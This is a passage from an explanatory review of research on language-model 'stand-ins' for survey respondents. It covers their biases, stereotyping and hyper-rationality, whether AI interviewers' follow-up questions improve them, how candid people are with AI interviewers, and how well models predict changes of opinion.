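Ideological bias means that the stand-ins' opinions lean in a consistent direction. Here they leaned towards trust in people and technology more than towards a political party. The stand-ins were more likely than their source people to say that most people can be trusted, and they objected less to employers using algorithms in hiring. In another study, participants judged donors who give money to both political parties. They thought poorly of these donors, especially when the donors seemed to want access to politicians. The stand-ins were more lenient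 and sometimes approved. This error is hard to notice because a charitable opinion of someone's motives seems plausible unless the reader knows that the source person is cynical.

Hyper-rationality means that a stand-in shows more knowledge or sounder reasoning than the person it represents. In the study of hidden fees, 400 people answered questions about what charges were for, such as a hotel's "resort fee" or a "restocking fee". The stand-ins' answers were far more accurate than the participants', although the prompt included an instruction to allow for human limits.

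Not every error of this kind is "hyper-rational". People are often more likely to accept an option when it is the default, and organ donation is a famous example from published research. The stand-ins showed a strong default effect for organ donation and none for a less familiar choice between energy plans, while the people they were built from showed the opposite pattern. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the organ donation result from its training data, in which case the stand-ins were repeating published findings whether or not they applied to these people.

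### The Stanford retest

Park and colleagues checked for these distortions in the 2026 version of their study. They used their own participants and mostly the General Social Survey, so the check was not a repeat of the Columbia experiment.

To test individuation, they took 200 participants and compared each stand-in's answers with the person's and with a generic model's.

| What the stand-in worked from | Agreement with the source person | Agreement with the generic model |
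|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 61% | 75% |
| Interview and survey answers | 73% | 64% |

Stand-ins built from demographic facts had the problem that Peng and colleagues describe. Stand-ins given the interview and survey answers resembled the person more than the generic model.

A similar test for stereotyping compared each stand-in's answers with the person's own answers and with answers predicted from the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Stand-ins built from the short self-descriptions agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Stand-ins built from answers to a two-hour interview and a long survey agreed more with the person, but only by 3.6 points.

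The accuracy gaps between groups shrank too. The gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points for demographic stand-ins to 2.7 points for stand-ins built from both interview and survey answers. That 2.7-point gap is no larger than the gap in people's own retest agreement. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

Park and colleagues also compared whole samples of stand-ins with the human sample on eight measures. The last column below shows the percentage by which the interview and survey answers narrowed the gap between the demographics-only result and the human one. For example, the spread of answers rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%, closing 17 of the missing 30 points, or 57%.

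| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Mismatch in how often people choose each answer, in scale steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
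| Share of variance along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median of the last column is 53.5%. None of the distortions disappeared, and hyper-rationality didn't shrink at all.

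The correlation between attitudes and ideology matters most for people whose views don't follow a party line. It averaged 0.26 among real people, so knowing that someone is liberal helps fairly little in predicting their view on any one issue. The correlation was 0.57 among demographic stand-ins. It fell to 0.38 among stand-ins given the fuller record, but they still make people look more predictable from their politics than they are.

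But these eight measures describe groups, and a group of stand-ins can have the right spread of opinions while matching those opinions to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues found something similar in a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had trained further on participants' earlier answers. The training raised the typical spread of the model's answers on the Columbia questions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the variance the model explained through people's particular views fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. The 73% and 64% are therefore more informative than the 53.5% about how well a stand-in matches one person.

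The two teams also defined some of the distortions differently. Park and colleagues tested for ideological bias by looking for a shift towards liberal or conservative answers and found almost none. They didn't test for the trust in people and technology that Peng and colleagues had found. They measured hyper-rationality by how close the stand-ins came to earning the most money in economic games, whereas in the Columbia study of fees the problem was too much knowledge. A stand-in built from a long interview might still explain a resort fee that the person interviewed has never heard of.

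### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that Columbia's questions were less closely related to the records behind its stand-ins. Stanford's records and test questions shared much of their subject matter, while the Columbia stand-ins had to use personality scores and shopping choices to predict opinions on subjects such as hiring software.

Results within the Columbia study fit this explanation. In one experiment, people rated how little control they felt they had, which is close to what personality tests measure. The full record raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555. Peng and colleagues chose this outcome because the contrast was unusually sharp, but it shows that the same model can use the same records to tell people apart when the question is close enough to what those tests measure. Correlations for privacy were near zero.

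Ahn and colleagues found a similar split in Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about support for a policy, the stand-ins' predictions of particular views accounted for 13.4% of the variance in people's deviations from the average. On 29 other questions they accounted for 0.4%, although people's particular views were about as strong there. The record includes each person's party and ideology, which probably help with policies but not much else. Political questions aren't always easy, though. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than usual on their political outcomes, which included participants' judgements of people who donate to both parties. A participant's own party gives little clue to those judgements.

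A study from a different country, using a different kind of survey, supports the same conclusion. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built stand-ins for 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that covers work, family, household spending and use of time. They tested the stand-ins on 183 questions held out from the panel. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the Columbia figure on the same measure. Giving the stand-ins more of a person's answers helped, though with diminishing returns. At full length, the original questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary. The score doesn't reflect opinions alone, because the panel also contains many facts that imply one another, such as having a job and having a commute. Still, the result shows that a record of survey answers can distinguish individuals well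 when the new questions come from the same survey.

The choice of metric makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best distance-based accuracy was 78.8%, only four points above the Columbia stand-ins', despite the threefold difference in correlation. So the near-tie between 0.748 and 0.746 doesn't prove that the full record was worthless. Demographic facts explained 2.2% of the variance in people's deviations when the randomness in the model's answers was turned off, half as much as the full record did. The metric can't account for the gap between 0.197 and 0.590, because both are correlations across people.

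A better model helps somewhat. The Stanford team's interview and survey answers corrected less of the error in average answers with the older GPT-4o than with Opus 5.5. But on the Columbia questions, Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, a DeepSeek model and two Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Turning off the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers raised the correlation to 0.232, higher than any change of model did. These models are all older than Opus 5.5, so a current one might do better on the same questions, though it would still have the same records to work from. Kinzinger and Hartmann, meanwhile, got their 0.590 from Qwen 3, an open-weight model from 2025.

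Stanford's use of interviews doesn't seem to explain why its stand-ins did better than Columbia's, which were built without them. The Stanford stand-ins built from survey answers alone were as accurate as those built from interviews, and they closed a median of 40% of the distortion gaps, against 42% with interviews. What a record contains seems to matter more than whether it came from a conversation or a form. An interview about someone's life might still have helped with the Columbia questions, because people mention things in conversation that no personality test covers. To find out, researchers would need to collect both kinds of record from the same people and test stand-ins built from each on the Columbia questions.

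## Do an AI interviewer's follow-up questions help?

Unlike a questionnaire, an AI interviewer can ask about what the person has just said. The Stanford study couldn't show whether this makes stand-ins more accurate, but two experiments from 2026 compared interviews that had follow-ups with interviews that had only fixed questions. In both experiments, the two kinds of interview produced stand-ins that predicted people's answers about equally well.

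### Three ways to interview a homeowner

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, studied 317 homeowners who had replaced windows or doors or might do so. An AI interviewer spoke with 139 of them, 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed questions, and professional human interviewers spoke with 24. The researchers randomly assigned people to the AI or the fixed questions, and recruited the group for human interviews separately, from the same online pool. That group was small because they budgeted roughly $5,000 for each format, and a session with a professional cost about $163, compared with $33 for either of the others.

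All three formats covered the same topics, including how people bought windows and what they thought of one window company. The fixed questions were already detailed. One asked people to describe their purchase, including what triggered it, what research they did, who else took part, what options they considered and how they narrowed them down. The AI interviewer, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, aimed to cover much the same points but asked about one at a time. One participant had found a cracked window after a storm. In answer to a series of short questions, the participant said that the repair would cost less than the insurance deductible, that ChatGPT had suggested contractors, that they had called three contractors for quotes, and that next time they would skip the insurance agent.

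A language model then counted the themes in each person's answers, and the customer needs, such as wanting lower energy bills.

| | AI interviewer | Fixed questions | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of speech | 8.1 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Words | 952 | 609 | 1,404 |
| Themes about the purchase (of 9) | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Themes about brands in general (of 4) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Themes about this company (of 6) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
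| Different needs found in 24 interviews | 112 | 76 | 109 |

The AI interviewer drew out more than the fixed questions did, and the answers it got still covered more themes after Deng and colleagues adjusted for length. It had no advantage on the opening topic, where it had only three turns. Its lead on brands may be partly an artefact, because the count covered only speech, and people in the fixed-question group ticked a box to say whether they had heard of the company.

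Interviewees don't necessarily notice this benefit. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), only 13 of 66 respondents said follow-up questions had helped them give more detailed answers.

### Predicting reactions to advertisements

Deng and colleagues built stand-ins for everyone in the AI and fixed-question groups, using a small model from Google's Gemini family. The full record for each person contained demographic facts, the interview transcript, and answers to four short questionnaires on habits such as looking for low prices. The stand-ins predicted how each person would react to the company's real marketing. People had rated two mailers and two commercials on five statements each, and had ranked two sets of three claims about windows. None of this material came up in the interviews, so the test avoids the overlap in the Stanford study.

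| Interview format | Record | Distance-based accuracy of ratings | Pairs of claims in the right order | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Demographic facts | 0.726 | 63% | 0.02 |
| Fixed questions | Full | 0.742 | 67% | 0.20 |
| AI interviewer | Demographic facts | 0.731 | 66% | 0.03 |
| AI interviewer | Full | 0.743 | 67% | 0.20 |

Guessing would put half of the pairs in the right order. Deng and colleagues report the rankings as Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.345 means about 67% were in the right order. The last column is a related rank correlation, calculated on the 12 of 20 rating questions where the answers varied enough.

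The full record made a small difference to accuracy. In the AI group, it cut the average error on a five-point scale from 1.08 points to 1.03, a change that could be due to chance. It made a clearer difference to individuation. Stand-ins that had only demographic facts were barely able to predict who would like an advertisement more than others did, while those with the full record had some success. The two interview formats gave almost the same results on every measure in the table.

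The stand-ins also wrote explanations of their answers, and the fixed-question group's explanations were slightly more similar to what people had written. That difference already existed when the stand-ins had only demographic facts, so it can't come from the transcripts. When the researchers repeated the work with GPT-5-mini, which can't process video, the gain from a full record again didn't differ reliably between the formats.

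Deng and colleagues conclude that interview data helps because of what people are asked about, and that how adaptively the interviewer asks matters little. Their data fit this, but the comparison is imprecise. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the study could have missed an advantage of about two points in rating accuracy for either format, which is more than the whole gain from the full record. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from follow-ups on this task, but not a small one. The full records in both groups also included the same four questionnaires, which may account for some of the gain over demographic facts and may have supplied some of what the follow-ups would otherwise have added.

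### Missing information and different reasoning

To find out why the stand-ins went wrong, the researchers had a language model give two ratings from 0 to 4, for the AI group only. The relevance rating measured how far a person's own explanation of their reaction could be traced back to their interview. The second rating measured how closely the stand-in's explanation matched the person's reasoning.

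Relevance was high for a participant who had worried in the interview about old windows wasting money on heating and air conditioning. Of the three claims, both the participant and the stand-in chose the one about reducing draughts, for the same reason. Relevance was low for a participant who explained their ranking by saying "quality of work is important", which had little connection to anything they had told the interviewer.

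Another participant, aged 72, had replaced windows with rotted frames. They ranked the claim about draughts first because they wanted an immediate benefit and didn't much care whether a window would last another 30 years. The stand-in ranked durability first, on the grounds that someone at this stage of life wants things that last. Both reasons depend on the person's age, but the interview covered only the rotted frames and not how age affected what this person wanted from a window.

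Both ratings predicted accuracy. With the other rating held constant, each extra point for relevance was associated with a 0.029 higher rating accuracy, and each extra point for similar reasoning with a 0.085 higher one. The second figure probably overstates the role of reasoning, because people explained why they had put a claim first, and a stand-in that happened to pick the same claim would tend to give a similar explanation.

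The stand-ins also gave more analytical reasons than people did, especially about the mailers and commercials. About 15% of people's reasons were direct reactions to what they saw or heard, such as the look of the handwriting on a mailer, compared with 3% of the stand-ins' reasons. The Columbia team described a similar hyper-rationality, but it explained little of the error here. Larger differences in style predicted lower accuracy only for the claims, where the styles were closest.

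Adding one similar past response to the record helped much more than follow-up questions did. Stand-ins predicted a person's ratings of one commercial more accurately when they also had that person's ratings of the other commercial and comments on it, and the same was true for the mailers. Overall, rating accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787, nearly four times the gain from adding the interview and questionnaires to demographic facts.

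Much of the gain from the extra response may come from learning how generously a person rates. This would explain why the extra response made no reliable difference in the rankings, which don't depend on how generous a rater is. A similar response is therefore good evidence of how someone uses a scale, but weaker evidence of what they will prefer.

In a further test, the stand-in still made errors when the researchers gave it the person's own comments on the item it had to predict. Its rating accuracy was 0.815, and it put 81% of pairs in the right order. A person's stated reasons evidently don't determine their answer, at least as this model interprets them.

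### Twenty-five dilemmas

In the second experiment, *Adaptive Interviewing for Persona Simulation in LLMs*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested stand-ins on personal and moral choices instead of advertisements. The stand-ins represented 46 people, most of them in their twenties and about evenly split between North America and China. An AI interviewer spent about an hour with each person. It asked one core question on each of ten subjects, such as fears, stress, boundaries in relationships and conflicts between values, and invited people to tell stories. After reading all ten answers, it asked follow-up questions about a few points that seemed unclear or especially characteristic.

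The participants then answered 25 questions about what they would do or think in difficult situations. Seventeen were multiple choice, seven used a rating scale, and one was a ranking. GPT-5 predicted the answers from different parts of the interview. The last 26 participants were also all asked the same four follow-up questions, so that Su and colleagues could compare fixed follow-ups with adaptive ones on the same people.

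| What the prediction used | All 46 people | First 20 | Last 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.365 |
| Most common answer among the others | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.426 |
| Ten core answers | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.391 |
| Core answers and adaptive follow-ups | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.402 |
| Core answers and fixed follow-ups | – | – | 0.394 |
| Summary of the interview | 0.388 | 0.393 | 0.385 |

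Adaptive follow-up questions scored 0.402 and fixed ones 0.394. Adaptive questions gave the better result for 12 of the 26 people, and fixed ones for the other 14. With the full transcript, the stand-ins were right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the same model when it knew nothing about the person and 40.7% for always choosing the most common answer.

With so few people, the study could easily miss a gain of two or three points. But the confidence interval for the full transcript against no information runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.1, so a gain as large as the nine points that Stanford's interviews added to demographic facts is unlikely here. The interview seemed to hurt slightly among the first 20 people and help slightly among the last 26, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

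On the rating-scale questions, the transcript may even have made the model less accurate. The model came within one point of the person's answer 81% of the time with no information and 68% of the time with the full transcript. This may be because the model stays near the middle of the scale when it has no information, and a transcript leads it to choose answers further from the middle.

The summary was about as accurate as the transcript it came from, but neither beat a model given no information about the person. Because the transcript added no accuracy that the summary could lose, this comparison is only weak evidence that summarising preserves accuracy.

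### Did the model use the passages it cited?

For each prediction, the model also quoted the passage that supported its choice. In an earlier version of the study, with only the first 20 participants, multiple-choice predictions that cited a follow-up answer were right 45.5% of the time, compared with 39.3% for those that cited only core answers. Su and colleagues took this as a sign that follow-ups help when the model uses them.

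The current version undermines that reading. With all 46 people, the figures were 44.5% and 39.7%, a difference that could be chance. Su and colleagues also tested other methods on the same two sets of questions. Always guessing the most common answer, which uses nothing from anyone's interview, was right 47.5% of the time where the model had cited a follow-up and 40.2% where it hadn't, because the model tended to cite follow-ups on easier questions.

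The quotations were nearly always genuine. In a repeat of the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 97% of them appeared word for word in the transcripts. But a real quotation can be irrelevant to the choice, or the model can add it to support an answer it would have given anyway. Checking a stand-in's quotations can therefore confirm that the person said those words, but it gives little evidence about whether the answer is right.

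DeepSeek's results leave open the possibility that follow-ups sometimes help. Where it cited follow-ups, adding them to the core answers raised its accuracy by 4.3 points. Elsewhere, adding them lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points, so the overall gain was close to zero. With the full transcript, it scored 35.7%, five points lower than always choosing the most common answer would.

### Auditing the errors

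Su and colleagues next had another AI, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 453 wrong multiple-choice answers to find where the errors came from. Following a decision tree, the auditor first checked whether the transcript contained the evidence needed to predict the person's choice. If not, the auditor counted the error as an elicitation gap. If so, it decided at what point the model had gone wrong.

| Where the prediction failed | Label | Share of errors |
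|---|---|---|
| The interview never drew out the evidence | Elicitation gap | 85.0% |
| The model missed evidence in the transcript | Retrieval | 3.8% |
| The model failed to put the evidence together | Integration | 4.4% |
| The model had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion | Reasoning | 6.8% |

If these labels are right, a better model or a better search of the transcript could fix at most about 15% of the errors. The model cited a passage in 434 of the 453 cases, which is another reason to distrust its citations.

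An auditor that knows the person's answer may judge the evidence with hindsight, so the researchers also ran a blind audit, in which the auditor saw the transcript and the question but not the answer. It looked for evidence favouring one of the options and rated its strength. It found such evidence in 404 of 782 cases (52%). The evidence was only an indirect sign of the person's disposition in 287 of these cases, a clearly applicable value or habit in 108, and an explicit statement about that kind of situation in 9.

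In those cases, the option that the evidence favoured was the person's actual answer 35% of the time, the most common answer was right 48.3% of the time, and GPT-5's own predictions were right about 43% of the time. Following the evidence strictly therefore did worse than mixing it with general expectations about people.

The audits seem to disagree, since one found that the evidence was missing for 85% of errors and the other found some evidence in half of all cases. This is probably because the transcripts contain many remarks that sound relevant to a dilemma but don't settle it. Such remarks are worse than no evidence, because a reader who trusts them will often pick the wrong option.

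The 85% is less certain because both auditors were AI systems, and they agreed only moderately on the labels after correcting for chance. The second auditor, from a different model family, put the share of elicitation gaps higher, at 90.5%. Human annotators checked only a sample of the model's citations and types of reasoning, and didn't repeat the audits.

The other problem is that people's own answers may have been unstable. The 25 questions included five pairs on closely related issues, worded differently, and people took the same side on both questions in only 32.6% of cases. Some of this may reflect real differences between the two situations. But if many answers depended on wording or mood, no interview could have predicted them, and the auditor would still have counted the errors as elicitation gaps. Su and colleagues didn't measure retest agreement, which would have shown how much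 of the 60% error was avoidable.

### Traits and decisions

Su and colleagues' explanation is that the interviews brought out people's traits rather than their decision policies. A trait is a general description of a person, such as "loyal" or "dislikes conflict". A decision policy is what someone does when they have to choose between two things they care about.

One of the dilemmas asks how the participant would respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. Suppose a participant has told the interviewer that they are loyal to friends and hate confrontation. Out of loyalty, they might talk it through to save the friendship, but to avoid confrontation, they might say nothing and make fewer plans. The transcript could describe both traits at length, with stories, and still not show which would decide their response. A follow-up question that asks for more about loyalty makes the transcript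 longer without resolving that uncertainty.

When a record doesn't show what a person would choose, the model predicts its own default choice. In the errors that the auditor classed as reasoning failures, GPT-5 tended to predict that people would talk to the friend and repair the relationship, when they had chosen to pull away or set a boundary. On another question, about a suspect and insufficient evidence, it predicted that people would strictly follow procedure, when they were more cautious. Across all 46 participants, the full transcript raised the number of correct predictions about the friend from 18 to 20.

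The results for personality give this explanation some support. The model also made two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular scheme that many psychologists consider unreliable. Among the last 26 participants, one of the guesses matched the type the person had reported in 42% of cases with the core answers, 46% with fixed follow-ups and 65% with adaptive ones. So the adaptive questions seemed to reveal something about people's personalities, even though they didn't make decisions easier to predict. But they made almost no difference for the Big Five traits.

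A longer record may not solve the problem either. One of the researchers, who was also a participant, asked an AI assistant with months of memory of their conversations to predict the same 25 answers. It was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the stand-in built from the interview and 50% for the model that knew nothing about the researcher. This comparison covers only one, unusually predictable person, and the assistant had already seen some of the study's materials.

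These findings cover one kind of question, mostly one predictor, and a small group of mostly young people. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might do better, though the blind auditor was a newer model and still found little in the transcripts that pointed to the right answer. Stanford's interviews helped most with facts and self-descriptions, which people often state outright, but people rarely mention unprompted what they would do about a friend who keeps cancelling.

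### Questions about past choices

Su and colleagues suggest making the interview more "decision-aware". The interviewer would ask what people did in past situations that forced a trade-off. Instead of asking what friendship means to someone, the interviewer might ask, "When did a friend last let you down more than once, and what did you do?" A good follow-up would ask what they gave up by acting that way and what would have made them act differently.

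Nobody has yet tested whether such questions produce better stand-ins. Deng and colleagues' result with the second commercial is mildly encouraging, since one reaction to a similar item helped more than a whole interview. But the benefit appeared in ratings and not reliably in rankings, and a dilemma is more like a ranking. For advertising, Deng and colleagues propose a related approach of building stand-ins from people's immediate reactions to similar material, because an interview mostly collects considered accounts of past decisions.

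Questions about past choices may not be enough. People misremember what they did and make their reasons sound more coherent than they were. Past choices also may not predict new ones, since someone who cut off an unreliable colleague may forgive an old friend. Answers are likely to be more useful when the questions are close to the decisions the stand-in must later predict, but the interviewer then has to know in advance which decisions matter. This is feasible for a company with a list of products to test, but a stand-in meant to answer anything would require a great many questions.

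Computerised adaptive tests, which Su and colleagues cite as an inspiration, pick each question to reduce uncertainty about the person's score. Su and colleagues' own interviewer followed up on whatever seemed unclear or characteristic, and Deng and colleagues' interviewer worked through a list of themes. Neither chose questions for how much the answers would help with prediction. The two experiments are therefore evidence against follow-ups that aim for a fuller conversation. An interviewer that looked for the most predictive question might do better.

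In a fair test, researchers would ask the same people both general questions and questions about past trade-offs, give each set equal time, and score the stand-ins on decisions that neither set covers. They should also measure how often people give the same answers about those decisions when asked again.

### Are people as candid with an AI?

A well-chosen question is of little use if people won't answer it honestly. Honesty is hard to measure because researchers seldom know the true answers, so most studies instead measure how comfortable people feel or how much they disclose.

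AI interviewers do fairly well at making people comfortable. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI as with a human when the subject was personal finances, crime or violence. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more at ease or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. The review *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) recommends AI interviewers for sensitive subjects on which people might give a human the socially acceptable answer, and for interviews that don't depend on complex follow-up questions.

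There is some evidence that people say more to an AI interviewer. Participants in *MimiTalk* (2025) spoke more frankly to an AI about subjects such as academic integrity. But the human interviewers got richer examples, including specific bad experiences, while the AI-led interviews stayed closer to conventional opinion. This is a mixed result for building a stand-in, because both admissions that someone would hide from a human and stories that distinguish them from the average person are valuable.

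The lack of an audience can also make people put in less effort. Some participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* gave shallower answers because they felt no need to elaborate for a machine. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared an AI with trained but non-expert humans in short text chats. Answers given to the AI were equally on topic and not detectably less specific, but people skipped more of its questions. The researchers can't say why, but people may have felt less social pressure to answer a machine, treated the chat more like a survey, or found the AI's repeated follow-ups tedious.

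Skipping a question can be better than answering it with a polite evasion, because a skip leaves a visible gap in the record, while the stand-in will later repeat the evasion's false statement.

People's voices also suggest that they treat an AI interviewer rather like a form. Deng and colleagues ran the recordings through software that estimates emotion from speech. People sounded more positive, energetic and assertive with a human interviewer than with the AI, and they sounded the same with the AI as when they answered fixed questions with no interviewer. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer above the midpoint for politeness, clarity and impartiality, and somewhat lower for compassion. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people disclose more to an AI when they fear judgement and more to a human when they want empathy. *AI-Conducted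 Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* advises against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics or deep emotional engagement. That advice is hard to reconcile with the recommendation in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* unless embarrassment and distress call for different interviewers.

What people tell an AI interviewer also depends on what they stand to gain. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes a hiring study in which AI interviews changed how applicants behaved, and the AI couldn't tell when they exaggerated. A volunteer in an anonymous study has little reason to exaggerate, but someone whose stand-in will later speak to employers or customers has more. If they do exaggerate, the interview record will describe the person they want to appear to be. None of these studies built stand-ins from the more candid interviews to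 test whether those stand-ins were more accurate.

A person's opinion may also change as they explain it. The OSU Democracy Institute's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs, some to a chatbot that asked up to three follow-up questions. The chatbot got more thoughtful and detailed answers than a standard survey, but explaining their reasons also seemed to make people's opinions slightly more extreme. A stand-in built from such a conversation may therefore record a slightly stronger view than the person held beforehand, and nobody knows how long the change in opinion lasts.

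## Predicting how a person's opinion will change

An interview records what someone thought at the time, so a stand-in built from it can reflect later changes of opinion only by predicting them. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this, using 54 people's answers to questions about what they would think if circumstances were different. The models were fairly good at inferring a person's current opinion, but much worse at predicting what that person would think after hearing something new.

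### Present views and updated views

The team, based mainly at MIT, recruited more than 120 people online. It dropped those who repeated themselves, kept challenging the task, said too little, or mentioned fewer than five distinct ideas. The 54 who remained are probably more talkative and cooperative than most.

Participants first filled in questionnaires on universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and denser housing. They rated their support for each policy from 1 to 10, and rated from 1 to 5 how much various reasons, such as privacy or fairness, mattered to them. They then rated their support again under hypothetical circumstances, such as denser housing cutting rents by 10–15% or universal healthcare saving their household $3,000 a year, along with the reasons most relevant to each scenario. Finally, a chatbot interviewed them about their thinking, usually in 8 to 20 questions and answers.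 It chose follow-up questions using a map of what each person believed causes what, which it updated during the interview.

In the first of two tasks, the models answered 356 questions about a person's present views. The correct answers came from parts of the interview that the model hadn't seen. For example, one participant had said that people will oppose a camera system they can't trust. The model had to say whether this person thinks more accurate and reliable technology has a positive or negative effect on support for cameras. The correct answer was "positive", and the model had to match it exactly.

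The other 1,386 questions were about updated views, meaning a person's ratings under a new scenario, whether or not those ratings had changed. In one scenario, the authorities would keep camera footage for only two days and check it only after problems. The participant rated their support at 8. A prediction of support counted as correct if it was within two points, so any number from 6 to 10 was correct. Predictions about reasons had to be within one point. This person rated privacy at 4, so 3, 4 and 5 were correct. Most of the questions were about reasons, because participants gave one rating of support and several ratings of reasons for each scenario.

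These changes of mind are hypothetical. The study, which EMNLP 2026 accepted for an oral presentation, covers what people say they would think, not how their opinions change over time, as Huxiu's Chinese article *麻省理工：靠访谈让AI模拟真人，这条路能走多远？* (2026) points out. Someone who expects lower rents to win them over may feel differently when a tower goes up next door.

### How accurate the predictions were

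| | Present views | Updated views |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Majority baseline | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-plus | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

Raw percentages from the two tasks aren't comparable, because one task has two options and the other uses a scale with a generous margin. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the majority baseline and retest agreement a model closes. Qwen-plus does best on present views, closing 62% of the gap, but it closes only 3% on updated views, so a model that does well on the first task may not do well on the second. The best model on updated views closes 38%, and GPT-4o closes 18%.

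The average error that Li and colleagues report for the majority baseline on updated views is too large to fit its accuracy on a five-point scale, so one of those figures may be wrong. The retest agreement is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 people. Eighteen repeated the tasks after 14 days, but the researchers dropped five after checking whether their demographic details were consistent, which may have removed some careless respondents and raised the score. Even so, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the retest on updated views is too wide to be an accident of who took part, with 95% intervals of 64–73% for the model and 81–90% for the retest. On present views the intervals overlap, and the best models might match a person's answers nearly as well as the person does on a retest.

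When the researchers dropped the generous margin and accepted only exact matches on updated views, no model scored above 36%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate on people's support for a policy (75%) than on the reasons behind it (67%), but its predictions of support were off by roughly two points out of ten on average. Its accuracy ranged from 33% for one participant to 90% for another. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

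### Does the model know the person or the topic?

To find out what the models were using, Li and colleagues swapped the interviews around.

| What the model received | GPT-4o, present views | GPT-4o, updated views | Qwen2.5-32B, updated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 58.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Another person's interview, same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| The person's own interview, different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% | 33.1% |
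| The person's own interview, same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% | 59.0% |

GPT-4o predicted people's updated views 23 points more accurately when given their own interview on the relevant topic than when given only demographic facts. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the model did worse than random guessing with demographic facts alone. With the interview, it beat the majority baseline by five points. Some of the gain may also come from survey answers, which Li and colleagues describe as part of the full record along with the transcript. The gain does depend on having the right person's record, since another person's interview did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy.

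Most of the gain also disappeared when the person's own interview was on another topic. With GPT-4o, about a fifth of the gain remained for updated views and none for present views. Qwen2.5-32B did better with a stranger's interview on the relevant topic than with the person's own interview on another.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models match remarks to questions within a topic and don't model the person. For example, one participant opposed denser housing because they thought it would bring crime. A model can answer a question about housing and crime by finding that remark, but to predict the same person's view of cameras, it has to infer that they put safety ahead of most other things. The participant did support cameras, as a way of preventing crime, and an attentive reader of the housing interview might have guessed this.

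Some people may be less predictable than others. Li and colleagues examined four participants using GPT-4o. For one, interviews on other topics gave 84% accuracy on updated views, not far below the 92% from interviews on the right topic. For another, they gave 30%, the same as with no interview. The low average may therefore be partly due to what the interviews covered rather than the model's ability, since many people's opinions on cameras may not reveal much about their opinions on housing. Giving human readers the same transcripts could help test this by showing how much better they predict the updated views.

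Whatever the cause, an interview about healthcare is a poor basis for predicting how someone would react to news about housing. GPT-4o gained about five points from an interview on the wrong topic, which was similar to the Stanford stand-ins' lead on questions without a clear basis in the transcript.

### Noticing a change and getting its direction right

A model predicting how someone's support for a policy will change can be wrong about whether the rating will move or about the direction. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time about whether a rating would move and 88.9% of the time about the direction. When people retook the questionnaire, they matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time on whether the rating moved and 96.7% of the time on the direction.

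Li and colleagues combine the two into one score that gives direction 70% of the weight. GPT-4o scores a respectable 77%, but the combined score hides the more serious weakness. Suppose someone supports universal healthcare at 6 out of 10 and then learns that it would save their household $3,000 a year. Almost anyone could guess that their support won't fall, but it is much harder to tell whether it will rise at all, because that depends on how they weigh the money against, say, longer waits.

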